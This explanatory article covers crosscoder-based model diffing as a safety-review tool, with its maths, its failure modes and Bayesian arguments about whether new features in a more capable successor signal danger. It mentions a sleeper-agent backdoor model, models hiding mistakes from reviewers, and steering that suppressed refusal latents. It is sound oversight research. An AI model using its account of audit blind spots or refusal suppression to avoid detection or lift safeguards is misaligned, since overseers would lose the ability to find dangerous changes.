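# New internal features in more capable AI models: what comparison with an earlier model can still show about safety

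## Background: comparing a new model's internals with those of an earlier one

Model diffing means finding what changed between two AI models by comparing their internals or outputs. It comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its main use in safety is to shorten reviews. When a developer has already judged one model acceptable and wants to release another, it compares the new model (the successor) with the earlier one (the reference model) and spends most of its effort on the differences.

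Programmers have worked this way for decades. To approve an update, they use a "diff" tool to list the lines that changed, and read those instead of the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of an update that changed 50 lines out of a million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the proposal to do the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. A literal diff of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be little help because further training can shift almost all of them slightly, and a reviewer cannot tell what any single weight means.

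Earlier methods mostly scored the overall similarity of two networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines model diffing as the attempt to identify the specific things that a training step introduced, amplified or put to new use. One can attempt this without examining internals. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, counts which words or pieces of words most often show the largest changes in predicted score after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Comparing internals could in principle catch a change before it appears in any output, but it needs a unit of comparison.

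### Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's working state for that token is a vector of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. Activations carry a great deal of information about the computation, but people can't read them directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train language models to translate activations into sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The methods most relevant here instead break the vector into parts.

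The working assumption is that a model's internals are made up of features, which are directions in its activations. Each feature stands for something the model represents or does, such as French text or an upcoming refusal. The further the activation vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Several features can be active at once, and their vectors add.

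Networks seem to hold far more features than their vectors have dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can have only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further directions must overlap with others. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once, but it means a reviewer cannot expect each coordinate of the vector to hold one concept.

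A sparse autoencoder uses that same rarity to separate the features. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation vectors have dimensions, and must reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. This constraint often leads it to learn directions that correspond to something a person can recognise. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, is an estimate of a feature. These estimates can be wrong because training can miss a feature entirely or merge two into one.

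Researchers are again disputing whether interpretability needs dictionaries. The usual reason for using them is that the single neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding (Anthropic, 2023). In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function when positive and negative activations are treated separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that bigger models need more neurons per token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. If neurons prove readable, a reviewer of a fine-tuned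 successor may not need a dictionary, because the successor's neurons still correspond one to one with those of the reference model. Shone and Dunlap compare models this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Models with different architectures have no such correspondence, so comparing them requires a way to match their internals.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

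A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two or more models at once, so that their features can be matched. The same text goes through both models. For each token $x$ this gives two activation vectors, $a^{\text{ref}}(x)$ from the reference model and $a^{\text{new}}(x)$ from the successor. Each model has its own encoder, a matrix $W$ that turns its activations into a score for every latent. The crosscoder adds the two sets of scores and sets any negative total to zero (the ReLU function):

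$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{ref}} a^{\text{ref}}(x) + W^{\text{new}} a^{\text{new}}(x) + b\right)$$

The result, $f(x)$, is a single code for both models. Most of its entries are zero, and $f_i(x)$ records how strongly latent $i$ is active. Two decoders then rebuild the two activation vectors from this one code:

$$\hat a^{\text{ref}}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{ref}} + b^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

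Every latent therefore has two directions, $d_i^{\text{ref}}$ in the reference model and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ in the successor. These may be quite different, but they correspond to the same entry of the code, so the crosscoder treats two features as the same if they become active on the same inputs.

Training adjusts all of this to make the following loss small, averaged over a large body of text:

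$$\|a^{\text{ref}} - \hat a^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{new}} - \hat a^{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

The two squared terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term adds a penalty for every active latent, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the code sparse.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it can eliminate a small but useful direction. Suppose a latent's direction in the successor has length 1, and a direction of length 0.1 in the reference model would improve that model's reconstruction very slightly. Adding the small direction raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1. If that increase outweighs the improvement, training pushes the small direction to zero. If the loss instead measured the two directions as one long vector, the penalty would rise only to about 1.005, and the small direction would stay.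 Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that no exclusive latents appear when the loss uses this joint length.

That gives a simple way to sort the latents. The relative decoder norm (a norm is the length of a vector) is the successor's share of the total length:

$$R = \frac{\|d^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d^{\text{new}}\| + \|d^{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Three invented latents, in models with only two dimensions, show the range:

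| $d^{\text{new}}$ | $d^{\text{ref}}$ | $R$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | shared by both models |
| (3, 4) | (0, 0.1) | 5 / 5.1 ≈ 0.98 | exclusive to the successor |
| (0.1, 0) | (3, 4) | 0.1 / 5.1 ≈ 0.02 | in the reference model, lost from the successor |

A latent at either extreme is model-exclusive, meaning that it helps to reconstruct only one model's activations. $R$ depends only on the lengths of the directions. If the directions in the first row were (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, $R$ would still be 0.5, although the two models might be using the concept quite differently. A value near 1 also doesn't prove that the reference model lacks the feature, because the training can produce such values artificially.

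Papers use different formulas and cut-offs to decide whether a latent is exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require an $R$ above 0.95, which means the latent's direction in that model is at least 19 times as long as in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger of them and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their cut-off of 0.9 requires a direction only five times as long, which is an $R$ of about 0.83. Counts of exclusive latents from the two papers are therefore not comparable unless the cut-offs are converted to the same scale and matched.

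Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in a 2024 note, which they presented as preliminary work. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Nearly all were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive ones were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand of the shared latents had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models, and the team suspected that these were old concepts put to new use. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Of 16,384 latents, about 225 were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

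Researchers have revised the design several times since, mostly to make the exclusive latents more trustworthy or easier to interpret. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to fine-tuning that changes only one narrow behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison from one reference model to several. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models into parts and towards work with more immediate safety uses, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

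Researchers test what an exclusive latent does by intervening while the model runs, because finding the latent does not show that it has any effect. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations, $a + \alpha d$, where a positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ablation subtracts the latent's current contribution, $a - f_i d_i$. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, steered a latent found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but not in a DeepSeek model. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and suppressing it made the model start writing out song lyrics that it would normally decline to reproduce.

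### Safety cases and the appeal of reviewing only the changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and quotes a definition that ties the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model that answers customers' questions would not cover the same model controlling a company's servers.

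*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out several forms the argument can take for AI systems. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that it could, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could, but can be trusted not to. The difference between inability and trustworthiness depends on the distinction between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do). The copyright latent illustrates this distinction. When it was suppressed, GPT-OSS-20B tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" but soon began making them up. Suppressing the latent changed the model's propensity to refuse without giving it the ability to recite the song.

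*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments as a separate category, in which a developer infers that a system is safe by showing that it is no worse than some baseline. An argument from model diffing belongs to this category. The developer concludes that the successor is acceptable because the reference model was acceptable and the differences between them are harmless. This conclusion depends on several premises, including that the comparison caught the differences that matter.

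Comparing internals saves effort, but its greater advantage is that it can reveal changes nobody was looking for. Safety tests are designed to find problems that somebody has already thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the copyright mechanism without knowing beforehand that it existed. Anthropic suggests that a diff might also have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this is speculation, since its researchers did not run that comparison.

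A diff of two programs lists every changed line, but a crosscoder gives only an incomplete estimate of how two models differ. The one that Kissane and colleagues trained accounted for about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, so it could have missed some differences. Anthropic says a single diff can surface thousands of unique features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to a real risk, and presents the method as a screening tool.

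### Fine-tuned successors and new architectures

How reliable the comparison is depends on how the developer made the successor. A fine-tuned successor starts from the reference model's weights and usually has the same layers and splits text into the same tokens, so the two models' activations can be compared directly. Minder and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope.

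When a successor has a new architecture, its layers may differ in number and width, its tokens may break in different places, and its internal directions have no correspondence to the older model's that is known in advance. Anthropic compares studying two models with the same architecture to checking next year's edition of an encyclopedia with a change tracker. It compares studying models with different architectures to checking an edition rewritten for French readers, where the editor needs a bilingual dictionary to see any changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on such pairs. They had to align the two models' tokens before training, and they used the middle layer of each model.

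A standard crosscoder produced hardly any clean separation between the models' features. In a comparison of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89. A modified version therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's decoder at zero there. Every latent in a reserved part has an $R$ of exactly 0 or 1 by construction, so $R$ can't show whether the feature is really exclusive to one model, and a separate test is needed.

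They call a latent "exclusive" to one model when the other model's activations contain no direct linear equivalent of its direction. For example, one latent exclusive to Qwen governs how closely the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's line. Llama has no direct linear equivalent of this latent, but it may still have some notion of the party's line.

### When the successor is more capable

Comparing models this way works best when the list of differences is short and predictable. A developer that has fine-tuned a chatbot to be more polite can expect a few latents related to politeness, and any others deserve attention because the training was not meant to produce them. Developers, however, mostly build successors to do things that the reference model could not. A successor will therefore have some new features, unless new combinations of old ones are enough for those tasks. Lindsey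 and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained one crosscoder on three models of increasing size. The middle layers of the two larger models shared a group of features that distinguished them from the smallest, which suggested to the team that qualitatively new representations appear as models grow.

A more capable successor should have features that the reference model lacks, and we should doubt a crosscoder that finds none. This means that a feature's novelty alone no longer signals a safety problem. A latent for a new method of proving theorems and a latent for hiding mistakes from a reviewer could both have an $R$ near 1.

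## Working out what a new feature can still tell you after a capability gain

To see what breaks when a successor gains skills, it helps to write the diff-based argument out in full:

1. The reference model is acceptable for a stated use.
2. Whatever the two models share is as acceptable in the successor as it was in the reference model.
3. Any harmful difference between the models shows up in the comparison as a new feature.
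4. The comparison finds no new features.
5. Therefore, the successor is acceptable for the same use.

New skills almost always bring new features, which makes premise 4 false, and the conclusion no longer follows.

The other premises can still hold after a capability gain, but none is safe to assume. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which reviewed 112 studies, found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline without stating how well the baseline itself was assured. This is a gap in premise 1. Premise 3 does not cover features the successor has lost, such as one that made the reference model refuse dangerous requests.

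Premise 2 is the easiest to overlook, because a new skill can make an old tendency dangerous. Suppose the reference model will answer any chemistry question but knows too little chemistry to be dangerous. A successor that is just as willing but knows much more chemistry could do real harm, and a diff would list the willingness as shared. Anthropic reasons, in its encyclopedia comparison, that new errors could have come in only through the added entries. That holds for an encyclopedia, where a new article leaves the old ones unchanged, but not for a model.

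A developer can still rescue the argument by replacing premise 4 with a weaker premise. The argument has three versions. The "nothing new" version above suits a small fine-tune that gives the model no new abilities.

The "everything new was reviewed" version replaces premise 4 with the claim that reviewers examined every new feature and found each one harmless. This can be true after a skill gain, but establishing it takes a lot of work. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, they found 5,129 Qwen-exclusive latents that were active and interpretable, and judged it infeasible to analyse them all by hand. Another 800 were active but did not meet their standard for interpretability, so more review time might not have shown that those were harmless.

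In the "what is new is bounded" version, the claim is only that the new features, including any unexplained ones, add no more than a stated amount of risk. This requires evidence about the latents as a group, but not a verdict on each one. Some risk remains, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that in established safety engineering a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept it.

Whichever version a developer picks, all of its premises have to hold, so small doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of a safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With four independent premises, the same overall confidence would require about 98.7% in each.

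### How far a new feature shifts the odds

New features might still be evidence of whether an update is harmful, even if they no longer settle the question. We can find out by comparing how often they would appear if the update were harmful with how often they would appear if it were harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) insist on this comparison in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous.

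In the paper's example, a team argues that its method of judging test results is sound because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record would be the same whether or not the method can handle the new requirements. The paper concludes that the record has no value as evidence without further information.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It divides the probability of the evidence $e$ under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by that ratio:

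$$\frac{P(\text{worrying} \mid e)}{P(\text{benign} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{worrying})}{P(\text{benign})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{worrying})}{P(e \mid \text{benign})}$$

Here, an update is "worrying" if it contains a change reviewers would want to stop, such as a new tendency to hide mistakes. The rates that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose 2% of updates are worrying, which makes the starting odds 1 to 49.

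Among updates that add no skills, exclusive latents appear in 5% of the benign ones and 80% of the worrying ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16. Finding exclusive latents therefore raises the probability that an update is worrying from 2% to about 25% (odds of 16 to 49). Out of 10,000 such updates, 160 worrying ones and 490 benign ones would have exclusive latents. If the diff is empty, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.4%.

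Now suppose that every update adds a skill, and that exclusive latents appear in 99% of benign upgrades and 99.8% of worrying ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.008, so finding an exclusive latent raises the probability of a worrying change from 2% to 2.02%. Worrying upgrades produce exclusive latents more often than before, but nearly all benign upgrades now produce them too.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure that divides the difference between the two rates by their sum, so worthless evidence scores zero. Exclusive latents score 0.88 without a skill gain and 0.004 with one.

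### Counting the new features, or finding none

Counting new features gives a reviewer little evidence of a worrying change if that change adds few features compared with the normal variation between upgrades. Suppose a benign upgrade produces 3,000 exclusive latents on average, with a standard deviation of 300, and a worrying change adds five more. If the counts follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for a count of $N$ is $\exp\left(5(N - 3002.5)/300^2\right)$. An upgrade with 3,600 exclusive latents, two standard deviations above average, has a ratio of 1.03, which raises the probability of a worrying change from 2% to 2.07%.

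Real counts are even less informative, because they depend heavily on how the comparison tool is set up. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model before training, so each model had about 6,553 exclusive latents. When they reserved 1% in another run on the same two models, each had 1,310.

When the number of new features isn't fixed in advance, it depends on the cut-off used to classify them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The latents did not fall into the three clear groups that earlier work had found with fine-tuned models, so the researchers had to choose a new cut-off of about 0.7. Without a clear gap between the groups, a small change in the cut-off can change the count.

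Counting only the latents that look important for safety doesn't help much either. Jiralerspong and Bricken asked a language model to flag such latents among those exclusive to each model, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content or hacking, and many closely resembled a latent on the other model's exclusive list. They singled out five latents, four in Qwen and one in Llama, as having the clearest meanings and effects. A successor that had just learned computer security would presumably gain many hacking latents for harmless reasons.

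If the crosscoder works, finding no new features would lower the probability of a worrying change to 0.4%. On the rates above, which assume a working crosscoder, an empty diff occurs in 1% of benign upgrades and 0.2% of worrying ones.

Suppose instead that one crosscoder in ten misses all the exclusive latents, regardless of what the successor is like. Empty diffs then occur in 10.9% of benign upgrades and 10.2% of worrying ones. Seeing one lowers the probability of a worrying change only to 1.9%, but raises the probability that the crosscoder has failed from 10% to about 92%. Even if only one crosscoder in a hundred failed this way, failure would account for about half of all empty diffs.

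Such failures do happen. As the background section explained, one version of the crosscoder's loss produces no exclusive latents, regardless of which models are compared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost no similarity.

### Looking only at what the new skills leave unexplained

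An observation is useful only if benign upgrades usually don't produce it. One candidate is the exclusive latents that remain unexplained after reviewers have traced the others to known new skills.

Suppose 2% of upgrades are worrying, and some remainder survives in 70% of those and 10% of benign ones. Finding a remainder then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises the probability that an upgrade is worrying from 2% to 12.5%. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or one third, which lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

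| Observation | Rate in benign updates | Rate in worrying updates | Ratio | Probability of a worrying change if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive latents, no new skill | 5% | 80% | 16 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Exclusive latents, new skill | 99% | 99.8% | 1.008 | 2% | 0.4% if the crosscoder works; 1.9% if one in ten fails |
| Unexplained remainder, new skill | 10% | 70% | 7 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

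This recovers much of the information lost because of the skill gain, but only if the rates are roughly right, and a developer would have to work to justify them.

The 10% is a false-alarm rate. To estimate it, a developer has to run the same procedure on past upgrades that added comparable skills and that it has good independent reason to think were benign. There won't be many. If 2 out of 20 such upgrades left a remainder, the best estimate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. Across that range, the probability of a worrying change after finding a remainder would vary from 4% to 54%.

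The 70% is a detection rate, and the developer can't estimate it from past upgrades unless some of them turned out badly. Otherwise, the developer would have to deliberately train models that gain both a skill and a hidden dangerous tendency, then measure how often reviewers who don't know about the tendency end up with a remainder. Planted tendencies may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, in which case the measured rate will be too high.

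Both rates also depend on how readily reviewers accept an explanation. Suppose lenient reviewers attribute almost everything to the new skill, and so find an unexplained remainder in only 2% of benign upgrades and 14% of worrying ones. A remainder is still 7 times as likely in a worrying upgrade. But finding none now lowers the probability that the upgrade is worrying only from 2% to 1.8%, because these reviewers usually find none even in worrying upgrades. A developer that reports no remainder therefore has to show that its reviewers were strict.

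The starting figure of 2% also matters, because testing can establish little without one. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows that if a system has run for a given number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number again is only about 50%. On that basis, assuring a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about 115,000 years of testing. Regulators still certify airliners because they never interpret the test results "in the absence of other information".

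For an AI model, the other information would include how the developer trained it and how its predecessor behaved in use. A capability gain may itself be a reason to start with a higher probability that the upgrade is worrying. If 4% of upgrades that add skills are worrying, the probability after finding no remainder is about 1.4%, twice the earlier figure.

It would be a mistake to present "0.7%" in a safety case as a measured value. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against numerical estimates and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. Such grades are enough for the main comparison here. New features are very likely whether or not an upgrade is worrying, but an unexplained remainder should be considerably more likely in a worrying one.

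### Using novelty to decide where to look

Novelty still helps reviewers decide where to look, and it can save them a lot of reading. Suppose the dictionary has 131,072 latents, as Jiralerspong and Bricken's did, and that 3,000 are exclusive to the successor, including all five worrying ones. A reviewer going through the whole dictionary in random order would read about 22,000 latents, on average, before reaching the first worrying one. Reading only the exclusive latents would reduce that average to about 500.

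That calculation assumes there is something to find. Novelty shortens the search, but the probability that the upgrade is worrying remains 2%. So a developer can use novelty to plan a review but cannot cite it as evidence in a safety case. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their method for planning reviews, and advise auditors to verify whatever the crosscoder finds.

Even as a search aid, novelty is limited, because reviewers can't use it to find an old feature that the successor has put to a new use. A relevant new feature can also rank low for novelty. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder, the latent closest to Chinese Communist Party alignment ranked 1,898th for exclusivity, so a reviewer who stopped after the top 1,310 would have missed it. Which features a crosscoder finds also depends partly on chance. When the researchers trained the modified crosscoder from three random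 starting points, all three runs found the broad party-alignment latent, but only two found the one about Hong Kong.

A search that finds nothing worrying is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would probably have found a problem if there were one. That depends on its coverage. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 3,000 exclusive latents at random, would recognise any worrying one they read, and find none. If a worrying upgrade contains five latents of this kind, the chance of missing them all is about 40%, and the probability of a worrying change falls from 2% to 0.8%. If it contains only one, the chance of missing it is 83%, and the probability falls only to 1.7%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment.

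When a search succeeds, the evidence comes from what the latent does. Jiralerspong and Bricken scored latents from 1 to 5 on how poorly their effects carried over to the other model, with 5 as the most exclusive. Qwen's party-alignment latent scored 5, but so did a Llama latent for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen latent for leap-year calculations. Steering set the party-alignment latent apart. When the researchers suppressed it, Qwen began to discuss the events of June 1989, which it normally refuses to do.

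## Checking that a feature is really absent from the earlier model

An unexplained remainder means little unless the latents behind it are really exclusive to the newer model. A comparison can mark a feature as new when both models have it, which causes false alarms and wastes reviewers' time. It can also miss a feature that is new, and then nobody reviews it. Crosscoders make both errors, and changes that reduce one often increase the other.

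### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues traced many false exclusives to the loss function of the original crosscoders. These are called L1 crosscoders, after the type of penalty in the loss function that keeps their code sparse. This penalty has two faults.

One reason a feature can wrongly seem absent from the reference model is complete shrinkage. The sparsity penalty can push the crosscoder's decoder direction for that model to zero, even when the direction is small but useful. The feature is still in the reference model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error.

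The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept across two latents. Suppose both models represent French text with a direction of length 1, and the feature is active at strength 2. A single shared latent would incur a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. One latent exclusive to the successor and another exclusive to the reference model would incur the same total penalty, 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared latent. A reviewer who saw the split version would conclude that the successor had gained one feature for French and lost another.

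### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues designed a test, latent scaling, that catches both faults. It takes the latent's direction in the successor and finds the multiple of it that best fits the reference model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{ref}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_x \left\| \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{ref}}(x) \right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

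$$\beta_i^{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\, \left(d_i^{\text{new}} \cdot a^{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

Fitting the same direction to the successor's activations gives $\beta_i^{\text{new}}$. The test result is the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{\text{ref}} / \beta_i^{\text{new}}$, which should be near 0 for a feature that only the successor has and near 1 for one that both models have equally.

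In a simplified case where a latent is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength in a model multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent is on. Suppose a latent is on for 1,000 tokens. The successor's activations contain the concept at strength 5 on all of them, and the reference model's activations contain it at strength 4 on 900 of them. Then $\beta^{\text{new}}$ is 5, $\beta^{\text{ref}}$ is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and $\nu$ is 0.72. The reference model clearly has this feature, even if the crosscoder gave the latent an $R$ of 1.

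To tell whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible, one repeats the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error. If the direction appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, the cause is decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the successor if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

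### Replacing the penalty

BatchTopK keeps the code sparse in a different way, without penalizing the lengths of the directions. The crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, on average 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. There is then no penalty for keeping a small direction in the reference model, but splitting French text over two latents uses two of the 100 active latents instead of one.

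Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents each, and repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. They counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
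| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The L1 crosscoder's latents fell into the same three clear groups that Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet. So a clean separation by relative norm does not show that the latents in the exclusive group are really exclusive to one model.

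A test of the latents' effects supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the 3,176 most exclusive latents from each crosscoder and split them into a more exclusive half and a less exclusive half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half. With L1, the more exclusive half did no better than the other.

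BatchTopK also found more genuine differences than L1, although its list of exclusive latents was much shorter. On Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Only 134 BatchTopK latents passed the cut-off for relative norm, so a list based on that cut-off alone would have left out at least 167 of the 301.

The medical and reasoning models are the closest in the table to a successor with new skills, and BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in either. With the looser standard of a ratio below 0.6, it found 158 in the medical model and 22 in the reasoning model. Training may have mostly adjusted old features, or the crosscoder may have missed new ones.

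### How a new feature can go missing

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why crosscoders tend to miss new features. A crosscoder's dictionary has fewer latents than the models have features, so not every feature gets one. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty once for each model, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. Its net benefit is therefore double that of a comparable latent exclusive to one model. An exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often to provide the same benefit.

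A feature that serves a rare skill may not get its own latent. Training may instead merge it with unrelated features or leave it in the reconstruction error. A shared latent that is active on similar text may also represent it, in which case the new concept would be mistaken for an old one.

The team came to this explanation after noticing that the exclusive latents in its own models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. To find out why, the researchers built artificial activations from features they had chosen. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were again active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, that difference disappeared. Real crosscoders are short of latents, as in the first case, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering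 all of a model's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites this as a case where an apparent difference between models came partly from how the dictionary was trained.

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave them a much lower penalty, so that these would absorb most of what the models have in common. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a certain tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the planted behaviour.

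Switching to BatchTopK does not remove the bias toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favored over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more exclusive latents, but the extra ones were mostly split concepts.

A simpler option for a fine-tuned successor is to subtract the reference model's activations from the successor's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that this recovered 88% of the gap in behaviour between Gemma's base and chat models. A crosscoder recovered about 60%, but so did its reconstruction error alone, so the crosscoder had missed information that mattered as much as what it captured. *Activation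 Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also found that the subtraction method captured a planted backdoor better than an L1 crosscoder, though using BatchTopK instead might have narrowed the gap. Subtraction only makes sense when the two models' coordinates correspond, which rules out most new architectures. It can also flag an old feature that has only become stronger.

### Reserving latents for each model

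The modified crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced in February 2026, the dedicated feature crosscoder, deals with the competition directly. It divides the dictionary in advance into latents for the reference model ($I_{\text{ref}}$), latents for the successor ($I_{\text{new}}$) and shared latents ($I_{\text{sh}}$). Leaving out constant terms, its loss is:

$$\left\|a^{\text{ref}} - \sum_{i \in I_{\text{ref}} \cup I_{\text{sh}}} f_i\, d_i^{\text{ref}}\right\|^2 + \left\|a^{\text{new}} - \sum_{i \in I_{\text{new}} \cup I_{\text{sh}}} f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}\right\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

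The last term revives latents that no longer activate. A latent in $I_{\text{new}}$ cannot help reconstruct the reference model, so training does not push it to become a shared one.

They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. They passed the second model's concepts through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with Anthropic's permanently shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

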